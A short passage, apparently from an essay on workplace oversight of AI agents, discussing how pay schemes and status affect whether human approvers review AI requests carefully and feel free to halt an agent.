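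Rewards also affect whether an overseer's intentions fit her role. An approver paid by the number of requests she clears has a reason not to read them, and one paid for each refusal has a reason to reject good requests. A company could instead pay a fixed premium for holding the role and reward the whole team for good results over a year.

Status matters as well as money. McKinsey warns that companies could quickly lose their best people by reducing them to checking the quality of AI output. A junior clerk may also hesitate to halt an agent that a director is counting on to meet a deadline. If the company wants her to use the stop button, it has to put her authority in writing and make sure a false alarm doesn't count against her at her next pay review.
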